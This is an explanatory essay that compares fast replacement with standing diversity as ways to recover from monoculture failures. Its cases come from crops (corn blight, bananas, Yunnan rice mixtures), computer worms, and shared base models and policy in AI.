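# Recovering from monoculture failures by fast replacement instead of restored diversity

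## What a monoculture failure is and what recovery requires

In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with one crop, often a single variety. Computer scientists have borrowed the word, and in its wider sense it means any system in which most units share a component, so one fault in that component can affect most of them. The units may be plants, computers or firms, and the shared component may be a gene, a program or a supplier. A monoculture failure happens when such a fault damages much of the system.

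People have often recovered from monoculture failures by *substitution* instead of the obvious remedy, variety. They replaced the faulty component with another, which could then become as universal as the first. In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, spread through US corn, most of which had the same cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus). Seed companies went back to seed with ordinary cytoplasm, and the crop recovered while staying highly uniform in other ways. The export banana trade grew almost entirely one clone, Gros Michel, until a soil fungus ruined its plantations over the first half of the twentieth century. The trade then switched to another clone, Cavendish, which is the usual supermarket banana today. In software, a flaw in a popular operating system or server program exposes every copy to the same attack. The maker normally releases a patch, which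 replaces the one faulty version with one corrected version.

### Sharing the part that fails

The units of a monoculture can differ in many ways and still share a weakness. The US National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) defines a crop as genetically vulnerable when its genes make it uniformly susceptible to a pest, disease or environmental hazard. The report treats uniformity in general as harmless, and farmers want a good deal of it. The danger comes from uniformity in the trait that governs susceptibility, and it grows with the area planted. Breeders used the Texas cytoplasm because it stopped corn plants from making viable pollen, which simplified the production of hybrid seed. The same gene also made the plants more susceptible to one race of a fungus, and the disease spread through many varieties that differed in other respects. Wild populations can share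 a weakness too. The American chestnut was genetically diverse, and a single fungus virtually destroyed it, though the Council calls such cases unusual.

Average measures of diversity can miss this sort of sharing. *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding* (Fu, 2015), a review of molecular studies of crops, reports that breeding had reduced diversity only slightly across the whole genome but substantially at individual chromosome segments. A crop could therefore look varied overall and still be uniform at the gene that a new disease exploits.

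Research on algorithms has moved toward the same view. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) widened the term to include systems that are merely built alike, for example from the same training data, which is the sense that fits corn.

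*Standing diversity* means different variants in use side by side before a failure, such as five wheat varieties in one valley or two operating systems in one office. A *reserve* is a set of variants that people keep and test but hardly use, and can multiply when needed. In *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984), the plant breeder Donald Duvick surveyed US breeding programs and counted 454 released corn hybrids in 1980, many of them little grown, and another 7,642 in advanced trials. Duvick also described "genetic diversity in time", in which one dominant variant replaces another. For example, Deltapine 16, the leading cotton variety of 1970, fell from 26% of the planted area to 1% in ten years.

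*Diversity in time*, or replacing varieties every few years, gives no protection when a fault strikes, because most units still share that year's dominant variety. It helps with recovery because growers and suppliers already know how to replace a variety.

### The four stages of replacement

*Replacement time* runs from the first failures until the shared component has been fully replaced. During this period, people have to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to that component, obtain a substitute, and roll it out. Any of these four steps can take most of the time.

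A uniform system may make the cause of a failure quicker to trace. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if every employer used the same hiring algorithm, discrimination might be easier to detect and remove, because each outcome would follow directly from a single ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes depend on how all the rankings interact and on which firm hires first. Their argument is based on a model of hiring and assumes that someone is looking for discrimination. Uniformity may also make a failure harder to notice, because there is no unaffected variant to compare against.

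Obtaining a substitute can take anywhere from no time to many years. According to the National Research Council, farmers in richer countries can often get a replacement crop variety quickly, but those in much of the developing world may have to wait, because their countries have little or no capacity to breed new varieties or produce seed. Designing, developing and testing a software security update takes days, according to *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003).

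The replacement then has to be rolled out, a step people tend to underrate. In July 2001, Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. It took sixteen days to fix the underlying flaw on most of them, and thousands still had it after six weeks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines in January 2003, even though Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, before the flaw became public. Farmers can be just as slow to replace vulnerable crops. Rust, a fungal disease, cut pinto bean yields in Colorado and Wyoming by 25 to 50% in 1981 and 1982. Several years and one lighter epidemic later, susceptible varieties still covered 40% of the pinto land in Colorado and neighboring parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

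Containment can allow more time for all this without replacing anything. Network operators, for example, can filter out a worm's traffic while others write the patch. CAIDA, an Internet research center in San Diego, calculated how soon such filters must act to hold a worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, if each infected machine tries ten addresses a second. The limit is just under three hours for filters that recognize the worm's content and less than 25 minutes for filters that block infected machines by address.

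### Failures that spread and failures that strike at once

Those deadlines exist because a worm is a *spreading failure*, which passes from unit to unit as a fungus does. In a *common-trigger failure*, one event sets off the same fault in many units at once. For example, hot weather during flowering can make pollen sterile across a whole uniform crop, and a program that mishandles a certain date fails everywhere on that date.

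Other fields make the same distinction. The European Central Bank (2009) distinguishes contagion, in which one bank's failure brings down another that had seemed solvent, from a broad shock that hits many banks at once, and adds that the two can occur together. Engineers speak of common cause failures, in which several components, usually identical, fail for a shared reason. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* notes that such failures directly undermine the benefit of redundancy. For example, a second, identical backup generator adds no protection if the same cold snap disables both.

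A common-trigger failure does not spread from unit to unit, so replacement cannot get ahead of it. Most of the exposed units have already failed by the time anyone notices. Fast replacement still shortens the outage, but only a fallback already in place keeps things running in the meantime: a second variant in use, a reserve at hand, or a return to an earlier version known to work (a *rollback*). Hedden and Raghavan caution against condemning algorithmic monoculture on the strength of "a quick analogy with agriculture". Their caution applies here because crop disease spreads from plant to plant, while a biased hiring algorithm does harm at every firm that uses it without spreading between them.

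### The arithmetic of spread

With a spreading failure, the question is whether replacement finishes before the damage does. Let s0 be the share of units first affected, d the doubling time (how long it takes for the number of affected units to double), and u the share of units that carry the fault. After time t the affected share is roughly

s0 × 2^(t/d), and never more than u.

Suppose that 0.1% of units fail at first and that 90% carry the fault. The affected share must grow 900-fold to reach its ceiling of 90%, which takes about 9.8 doublings. If only 45% carry the fault, the failure reaches its ceiling after about 8.8 doublings, one doubling sooner. Halving the exposed share therefore halves the worst case but leaves no extra time to respond, unless it also slows the spread.

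Reducing the number of vulnerable machines slows the spread of some failures. Code Red picked Internet addresses at random, so most of its attempts hit nothing vulnerable. Moore, Shannon and colleagues write the contact rate of such a worm as r × N/2^32, where r is the number of addresses that an infected machine tries per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 is the number of possible addresses. Halving N halves the contact rate, which doubles the doubling time. The table applies this to the example above, using Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes.

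| Share carrying the fault | Doubling time | Doublings to the ceiling | Time to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37 minutes | 9.8 | 6.1 hours |
| 45%, spread not slowed | 37 minutes | 8.8 | 5.4 hours |
| 45%, spread slowed in proportion | 74 minutes | 8.8 | 10.9 hours |

Real growth slows before all the vulnerable units have failed, because affected units increasingly contact others that are already affected. In the standard model, di/dt = βi(1 − i), where i is the affected share of the vulnerable units and β is the contact rate, about half of the vulnerable units have failed by the times in the table. Reaching 90% takes about three more doubling times.

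Gaining five hours matters if replacement takes eight hours, but helps little if it takes sixteen days. The Slammer worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that a similar worm could infect a much smaller population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, which is slower but still too fast for people to respond. Some failures also spread just as fast when vulnerable machines are scarcer. For example, a worm that carries a list of vulnerable machines wastes no attempts on others.

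### When variety stops the spread

Reducing the share of units that carry the fault can also stop a failure altogether. In epidemiology, R0 is the average number of others that one infected individual infects when everyone is susceptible. If a share u of units carries the fault and units meet at random, each affected unit passes the failure to an average of u × R0 others. The failure dies out if u × R0 is below 1. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) give the equivalent rule for vaccines in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, where making a randomly chosen share of 1 − 1/R0 of a population immune prevents an epidemic. For R0 = 3, that share is 67%, so less than one third of units can carry the fault if the failure is to die out.

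Variety short of the threshold still reduces the damage. With R0 = 3, cutting u from 90% to 45% lowers the number of units that each affected unit passes the failure to from 2.7 to 1.35. The failure still grows, but it stops after reaching fewer units. Vegvari and colleagues also give an equation for the eventual size of an epidemic, P = 1 − e^(−RP), where P is the share finally infected and R is the number that each case infects at the start. Applied to the exposed units, the equation gives a final toll of about 82% of all units in the first case and 21% in the second, so halving the exposure cuts the damage by about three quarters.

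These results hold only if affected units stop passing the failure on fairly soon. Crop tissue dies and patients recover, but an infected computer may keep infecting others until someone cleans it. At Code Red's early pace, a machine left infected for one day would have infected about 27 others, and the vulnerable population would have had to shrink to less than 4% of its size for the worm to die out. Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that worms spread so quickly, and repair is so slow, that most of the threshold assumptions in earlier work on computer viruses are invalid.

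Random mixing is also a strong assumption. People meet in households and workplaces, and some have far more contacts than others. In one simple model of COVID-19 that allowed for age and uneven contacts, the immune share needed was 43%, almost a third less than under random mixing. R0 is hard even to define when transmission is mostly between neighbors. For crops, the layout of the fields matters. If one half of a country grows one variety and the other half grows another, only 50% of the national crop is susceptible to a disease of the first variety, but close to 100% of the crop in the fields around an outbreak is.

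In *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?*, Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer (2014) modeled plantings in which the seeds of different varieties are thoroughly mixed and every infected plant is equally likely to infect any other. They consider this a fair approximation for windborne diseases and small plots. In their model, a mixture of two varieties suffers less disease overall than either variety alone, provided that each disease specializes in one of them. Field trials have mostly also found less disease in mixtures, but the size of the effect varies widely. In the experiments they cite, mixtures reduced stripe rust in wheat by between 13% and 97%.

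### What AI systems share

AI systems are a monoculture in the wider sense, since many products and later models derive from a few large *base models*. Rival base models also share overlapping training data, near-identical architectures, similar methods of later training, and distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses the term "component sharing hypothesis" for the idea that such sharing makes systems fail the same people, although Bommasani and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a common base model did not always have this effect. How a model is replaced depends on who runs it. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can redirect every request to an earlier version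 or a successor, and its customers then have to check that their products still work. The maker of an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies, so each operator has to switch. If the fault arose in the training of a base model, a full repair may mean retraining that model and then everything built on it.

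## The case for relying on fast replacement

Systems usually become uniform because one variety yields the most or one program costs the least to run. Supporters of fast replacement want to keep that advantage and deal with faults as they appear. Their best argument is that maintaining diversity can lose more over time than occasional failures do. Suppose diversity would reduce the harvest by 3% every year because some farmers would have to plant a second-best variety, and a serious disease strikes once in ten years. Uniformity then produces more overall as long as each outbreak destroys less than 30% of one year's harvest beyond what a diverse crop would lose. The faster breeders can replace the susceptible variety, the smaller that extra loss is, and the less reason there is to accept a lower harvest every year.

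### Duvick's survey of plant breeders

Duvick made this case for US agriculture in his 1984 paper. He worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, so he knew firsthand how varieties were replaced and had a stake in the answer. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee had concluded that US crops were genetically vulnerable and called for more varieties in the fields. To find out what had changed, Duvick sent questionnaires in 1981 to the leaders of 125 breeding programs for cotton, soybeans, wheat, sorghum and corn. He received 101 replies, two thirds of them from public programs.

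By 1980, farmers had spread their planting across somewhat more varieties. The six leading cotton varieties covered 38% of the cotton area, down from 68% in 1970, and corn growers relied less on a few parent lines. The top six wheat varieties' share barely changed, from 41% to 38%. But most of the leading varieties were new. Breeders estimated that a successful variety lasted from about seven years in corn to nine in soybeans and wheat, and most expected these lifetimes to shorten as private companies released more varieties. So farmers were replacing a crop's main varieties within a decade even when no disease forced them to.

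Duvick arranged the possible replacements in layers. Varieties already on sale came first, because seed companies could multiply them very quickly. There were about 30 each for cotton, soybeans and wheat and 134 for sorghum, far fewer than for corn. Next came varieties still in trials. Corn had thousands of entries in advanced trials and about 60,600 more in preliminary trials. After these came the populations from which breeders select new lines, and finally the gene banks, which store farmers' traditional varieties and wild relatives of crops. Each layer is more diverse than the one before it but further from being ready to plant. Corn breeders could also cross existing parent lines in new combinations. They had at least 2,800 acceptable lines, and crossing 500 of them in every possible pair would produce 124,750 hybrids.

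Such numbers help only if some of the plants resist the disease that turns up. When maize chlorotic dwarf virus appeared in the southern Corn Belt, breeders found resistance in high-yielding lines with some Cuban ancestry. When downy mildew attacked corn in south Texas, several ordinary Corn Belt lines proved resistant, while a set of lines from Caribbean and Central American varieties had no resistance. This surprised Duvick, who had expected breeders to depend on exotic plants for new resistance. But he picked these cases because they were successes, and the breeders who told him they had corrected such problems in "acceptably short times" were judging their own work.

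Of the breeders, 10% called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, 44% had some concern, and 46% thought it was not serious. Public breeders worried more than company breeders. In wheat, which had suffered repeated rust epidemics, a third of the public breeders called the problem serious and none of the company breeders did. Duvick suggested that public breeders may take a longer view, and that company breeders, who have to respond first when a disease strikes, were drawing on successful experience. The replies measure confidence, which is weaker evidence than a record of how long replacements took.

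### Diversity that does not show in the field

Duvick expected US fields to stay uniform because farmers quickly learn which varieties pay best and insist on planting them, harvesting machines suit plants of a particular shape, and only a few combinations of genes give top yields in any one region. He did not think this would lead to disaster, because modern breeding supplies four kinds of diversity that outsiders seldom notice. Besides diversity in time and diversity in reserve, he named diversity through anticipation and "transportable" diversity. Diversity through anticipation means that breeders hear of diseases in other parts of the world and can breed resistance before the diseases arrive. As an example of transportable diversity, rain in the spring of 1981 delayed planting in southern Ohio and Indiana until the usual corn hybrids could no longer ripen before frost. Seed companies moved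 in hybrids bred for shorter seasons, and farmers still got a crop.

Preparing a replacement in advance can cut replacement time almost to nothing, but only for diseases that someone has foreseen. Bringing in a replacement from another region works when that region already grows a suitable one.

Duvick also denied that diversity gives reliable protection. His examples included the American chestnut and the elms that Dutch elm disease killed despite their great variety. Smale (1996), in *Understanding Global Trends in the Use of Wheat Diversity*, likewise concluded that diversity in itself is no insurance against disease in wheat. But the trees make a poor argument for uniformity, because nearly all of them were susceptible to the disease that struck their species, and nobody had resistant trees to plant in their place.

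Duvick himself was dissatisfied with the margin of safety. He wanted more varieties of each crop, with more useful differences among them, and thought that soybean and wheat breeders depended too much on all-or-nothing resistance to disease. He worried that some universities were neglecting basic breeding work in order to release their own varieties. He was most critical of the government agencies that funded the gene banks, calling their stinginess "inexcusable". About two thirds of the breeders used the gene banks, but only 43% were fully satisfied with them, and some complained that stored seed was being lost for lack of money. So fast replacement still requires someone to pay for diversity, but in gene banks and breeding programs instead of in the fields.

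### One platform to defend

In computing, the argument is mostly about the cost of maintaining several different systems. In 2003 the security expert Bruce Schneier and several colleagues warned in a paper that software monocultures were dangerous and that Microsoft was the largest creator of them. Schneier qualified that warning in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Partly for this reason, the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier also credited how quickly defenders can develop and distribute patches.

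He added that diversity is expensive. An office that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs more expertise, and one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Two systems also don't provide much diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and an attacker who needs only one way into the network has two systems to try. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) gives some support to this view. In its simulations of attacks on networks, diversity did not always improve security, and its effect depended largely on how secure the different programs were.

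Schneier's remark that "two is little better than one" is too harsh for some attacks. A second operating system limits the damage from a worm that harms only the machines it infects, although it gives attackers another way in when one breached machine opens up the whole network. Schneier did call monoculture dangerous and diversity important, but he thought protecting the existing infrastructure was a better use of time and effort.

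Two computer scientists at Cornell University, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, defended uniformity more directly. The US Air Force planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and in 2007 they brought experts together to assess the risk. In their workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), they distinguished three kinds of attack:

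- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. A single configuration prepared by experts is a good defense, because they can take more care over it.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity can help the attacker here by offering a wider choice of weaknesses for getting in.

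They advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to add automated diversity against technology attacks. Automated diversity tools randomly rearrange how each copy of a program sits in memory without changing what the program does, so an attack written for one copy is likely to fail on another. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. The drawbacks are that the method works only with some probability and tends to turn a break-in into a crash. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded more generally that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defense.

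That conclusion supports fast replacement only in part. Randomized memory is itself a form of standing diversity. The workshop also set aside the ease of patching a uniform system, the benefit that matters most for replacement. Its participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, but had no data on how common they were.

### Correcting AI systems after release

OpenAI's version of the argument is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems in steps and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a company post from early 2025, explains the reasons. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could practice only by treating weaker systems with great caution, which is why OpenAI at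 first withheld its GPT-2 language model. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers could learn from each one how to make the next safer.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI did acknowledge in the post that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it might have to restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or secure settings. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the approach: "We will not get everything right, but we will learn quickly and course-correct." He added that OpenAI needed to make its systems safe and continue its technical work on alignment.

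Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also favor recovery over prediction, though they start from the view that AI is an ordinary technology that will spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that people cannot reliably identify AI's risks before deployment, so policymakers should concentrate on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Its proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and wider use of AI by defenders. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that institutions will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts".

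They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because many products would then depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. They cite the Windows worms of the 2000s as a warning. They want more competition among suppliers, including open-weight models. Their argument therefore supports correcting AI after release, but not replacing one universal model with another.

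Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, returned to the worms as an example of successful recovery. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at patching, all without governments restricting access to computers or the Internet. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended and that governments have invested too little in resilience. They blame weak policymaking, but defenses that were never funded can't protect these systems, whatever the reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current efforts at resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested, although some measures, such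 as the response to cyberattacks, are relatively mature.

### The conditions for fast replacement

Each of these arguments holds only if people notice the fault early, have a sound substitute in reserve, roll it out quickly and survive the losses in the meantime.

Uniformity can help provide early warning of failures. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, proposed that many copies of the same program watch for flaws and attacks and alert one another. Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues (2010), in *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, built a preliminary system in which machines share diagnoses and responses. Such warnings help mainly against spreading failures and much less against common-trigger failures. For AI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats incident response as necessary where prevention is difficult, but notes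 that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for.

Even a large reserve may not contain a working replacement. Duvick noted that in every crop a pest can arise that overcomes all the varieties currently suited to the region. The thousands of entries in advanced trials then no longer provide a quick replacement, and breeders have to search gene banks and related species. Similarly, an AI company can recover by returning to an earlier model only if that model does not have the same fault.

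The speed of rollout depends on local institutions. Smale found that among developing regions in 1990, farmers replaced wheat varieties fastest in Mexico and Guatemala, fairly slowly in South Asia, and slowest in North Africa. Seed prices and the systems for multiplying and distributing seed affect how fast farmers change varieties, so Duvick's confidence in US breeders may not apply to other countries.

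Finally, comparing yearly costs with occasional losses works only if people can recover from each loss. A country that can import grain may accept a bad harvest every ten years in return for higher yields in the other nine, but no saving makes up for a loss that ends the enterprise. *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, allows for this. It defines resilience to include rapid recovery from disruptions caused by AI, but it also calls for an international organization that could help slow the development of the most advanced systems when needed, so that safety and resilience can keep pace.

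## The case for having diversity in place before a failure

Replacement begins only after someone has noticed a failure and traced its cause. Diversity already in the field limits the damage from the first day, even before anyone knows what is wrong, and it can work against faults nobody foresaw. The best-known statement of this position is *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), which a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote in response to the corn blight of 1970.

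### The Academy's warning

The committee asked how uniform the country's other crops were, and therefore how vulnerable they were to epidemics. It found that most were "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable" (quoted in Fowler, 1983, *Reaping What We Sow*). According to its figures for 1969, two pea varieties covered 96% of the pea area, nine peanut varieties covered 95% of the peanut area, and four of the 82 potato varieties covered 72% of the potato area. Nine of the 269 wheat varieties available to farmers covered half the wheat area.

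The committee wanted breeders to diversify the genetic foundations of the major crops, which for corn meant developing new and unrelated types. *The Department Of Agriculture Can Minimize The Risk Of Potential Crop Failures* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists seven other tasks that the committee set. They included testing US crops against foreign pests, watching for hazards in new farming practices, and continuing to collect and store seed. Much of this would also speed up replacement, so the committee was asking for better reserves as well as more varied fields. The auditors found that, nine years after the committee set these tasks, the Department of Agriculture had no working long-term plan for its seed collections and had never updated the 1969 figures.

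Adams, a member of the committee, compared bean varieties on 36 chemical and agronomic traits, combined the results with the area planted to each variety, and concluded in 1977 that pinto beans faced the highest risk of an epidemic. The rust epidemic followed within five growing seasons in Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk according to the National Research Council. It caused $15 million to $20 million in damage in 1982 alone. One correct forecast is weak evidence for the method, but it shows that people can sometimes measure a dangerous uniformity years before it causes harm.

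### Past rescues and the next one

Duvick replied to the Academy that breeders could supply resistant varieties in time. Jack Harlan, a plant geneticist at the University of Illinois, was an early critic of the loss of traditional crop varieties, which he called a "genetic wipeout" in a 1972 paper, according to the Crop Trust's *Jack Harlan* (2025). He accepted that breeders had supplied resistant varieties in time up to then, except during the Irish potato famine, which came before plant pathology and genetics existed. But he wrote that crops were growing more vulnerable and that "there is no assurance that we can always react in time."

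Simple statistics support him. Suppose breeders have made twenty successful rescues in a row, each with the same chance of failing. At the 95% confidence level, that record is still compatible with a one-in-seven chance that the next rescue fails. If vulnerability is rising, the record is even weaker evidence that the next rescue will succeed.

Harlan also thought the world's seed collections were "shockingly deficient", and later tests lent this some support. The National Academies' *Crop Diversity* describes tests at the main US seed store between 1979 and 1989. Of the store's 232,210 samples, 8% had a germination rate below 65%, and the rate for another 21% was unknown. Stored seed can decay unnoticed, while farmers test the varieties in their fields every season. Stored varieties also stop evolving alongside the diseases that attack them.

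Even an effective replacement variety can be scarce. Wheat blast reached Bangladesh in 2016, and a resistant variety followed shortly afterward. In *Mix and manage*, Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues (2024) report that there was still too little seed of it eight years after the outbreak. They also found that mixing varieties could maintain wheat yields under heavy disease.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

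The best-known field test of standing diversity took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China. Rice blast, an airborne fungus, thrives in the cool, wet climate there. Glutinous (sticky) rice sells for more than hybrid rice there but is much more susceptible to blast. Before 1998, farmers had to spray it with fungicide three to eight times a season.

Youyong Zhu and colleagues described the test in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000). Thousands of farmers planted single rows of glutinous rice between groups of four to six rows of resistant hybrid rice, on 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in 1999. They planted some fields with only one variety for comparison. Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixed fields. The hybrid rice yielded as much per hectare as it did alone, and by the end of the second year the farmers had stopped spraying, as Berkelaar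 (2004) recounts.

The glutinous rice also yielded 89% more than when grown alone, but it filled at most about one row in five, so the total harvest rose by much less. In a later trial, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) called the layout an additive design, meaning that the glutinous rows are added to a normal stand of hybrid rice.

Disease control accounts for only part of the gain. Tall glutinous rice tends to fall over, and its shorter neighbors help hold it up. *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China* (2009) treats this as an important additional advantage, but reports that the two varieties hardly complemented each other in their use of resources. According to Rice Today, when Sichuan province tried the method in a drought year with little blast, mixed fields still produced 0.5 to 1.0 ton more per hectare than hybrid rice alone.

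Zhu's team had several explanations for the drop in disease. Spores had farther to travel between susceptible plants, and the heads of the tall plants probably stayed warmer and drier. The mixed fields also had many strains of the fungus, none of them dominant, while one or a few strains dominated the single-variety fields. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* (2016) adds another possibility. The two rices belonged to different subspecies, and strains specialized on one may have infected the other poorly. If so, two closely related varieties would protect each other less. Zhu's team did find that some pairs of varieties gave no control of blast.

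### Harvests that have to be uniform

Yunnan's farmers harvested by hand, so they could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart. A combine harvester can't do this, and the National Research Council warned that mixtures may cause problems for processors, especially of wheat. According to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, some wheat growers in the US Pacific Northwest get around this by mixing varieties that buyers will accept together.

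Results in other crops have also been more modest. When the Yunnan researchers alternated blocks of wheat with rows of broad beans, wheat rust fell by only 19 to 27%, although the combined crop yielded about a quarter more.

The best answer to the harvest problem comes from Niigata, a rice-growing prefecture in Japan. Its most prized rice, Koshihikari, is extremely susceptible to blast, but buyers want that variety specifically. Breeders crossed individual resistance genes into it, then crossed the offspring back to Koshihikari five to seven times, until the lines were nearly identical apart from those genes. In 2005 the prefecture switched all 94,000 hectares of its Koshihikari to a blend of these lines that was 70% resistant. Officials tracked the strains of the blast fungus and changed the resistant lines every two or three years.

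Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*, report that leaf blast averaged 46.1% in the decade before Niigata switched to multilines and 9.5% in the fifteen years after. The comparison has no untreated region as a control, and cleaner seed may have contributed to the drop. Niigata kept its rice uniform in the traits buyers notice and varied only its resistance to blast. Birman and Schneider's randomized memory does much the same for software. However, seed takes two years to multiply, so officials have to choose each blend at least that far ahead.

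### Several operating systems

*CyberInsecurity* (2003), a paper by Daniel Geer, Bruce Schneier and five colleagues, made this argument for computing, though Schneier later qualified it. Microsoft's Windows ran on more than nine in ten desktop computers, so most of the world's machines were open to the same worms at the same time, and each infected machine could attack all the others. The paper blamed Microsoft for tying its programs closely to Windows, which made the software more complex, and so more prone to flaws, and made it harder for customers to leave. It proposed requiring Microsoft to publish the details that rivals needed to make compatible products and to offer comparable versions of Office for other systems. It also suggested that governments could require that no operating system run more than half the computers in a critical industry. A trade association that included Microsoft's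 competitors published the paper, which gave critics a reason to discount it, but the technical argument doesn't depend on who published it.

The main objection, which Schneier later raised, is that a second system means extra work. A simple example shows the benefit of that work. Suppose that each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that disables every machine running it, and that the flaws are independent.

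| | One system | Two systems, half the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing every machine | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of losing exactly half | 0% | 18% |
| Average share lost per year | 10% | 10% |

Adding a second system leaves the average loss unchanged, but makes failures almost twice as frequent and total failure ten times rarer. This tradeoff is good for a hospital network, which can treat urgent cases if half its computers work but not if they all fail. An office that mainly fears data theft would be worse off, because a second system gives thieves another way in.

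In crops, by contrast, variety can lower the average loss as well, by slowing or stopping the spread of disease.

### Why diversity seldom returns by itself

Growers and buyers often have little reason to choose diversity, even when it is worth having. Suppose a less common wheat yields 3% less each year than the common variety. Once in ten years, when disease strikes the common variety, planting the less common wheat saves the farmer 20% of a harvest and saves the neighbors another 20% between them, because the disease spreads less. Over the decade, the farmer gives up 30% of a harvest and prevents losses of 40%, but receives only half of those savings and so does better with the common variety.

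The USDA Economic Research Service's *Crop Genetic Resources* makes the same argument in general terms. Individual farmers have limited reason to consider the wider consequences of uniformity, and may accept more variable harvests in return for higher average yields. Similarly, keeping traditional varieties in use helps future breeding everywhere, but the farmers who grow them get almost none of that benefit.

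Farmers may even keep a variety they have been told to drop. India took the wheat variety Sonalika off its recommended list because it was susceptible to leaf rust. But growers kept planting it over vast areas because it ripened early, had the right grain color and suited farms that grow several crops a year.

Diversity sometimes recovers. The six leading parent lines of US corn fell from 71% of the hybrid area in 1969 to 43% in 1980. But many hybrids with different names had closely related parents, and a comparison of hybrids sold in 1981 and 1986 found no change in overall diversity. Spring bread wheats in developing countries did become more diverse over thirty years, according to a study cited by the Economic Research Service. Fu describes a pooled analysis of 44 studies, which found that the diversity of newly released varieties across crops fell by 6% before the 1960s and rose afterward.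 Breeders can offer more diverse varieties, but farmers may still all choose the same one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a similar trap exists for algorithms, even without a failure. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, by taking the best remaining candidate on their list. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list.

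For example, three candidates might be worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. In the Mallows model, one of the error models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If that factor is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, recruiters put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.8%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

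| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with 61.8 instead of the 62.1 they had before. With separate recruiters, the second firm to choose has a fresh ranking, which may put at the top a good candidate whom the first firm underrated. With a shared algorithm, it can only take the second name on the first firm's list.

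The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and it disappears when the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such traps exist for a broad class of ranking errors, but they did not show that real employers are in one.

### Keeping AI suppliers varied

Some recent policy proposals are meant to counter this pull toward a single supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call for more AI developers, including makers of open-weight models. The US government's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also supports open-weight models, partly so that start-ups need not depend on a closed supplier.

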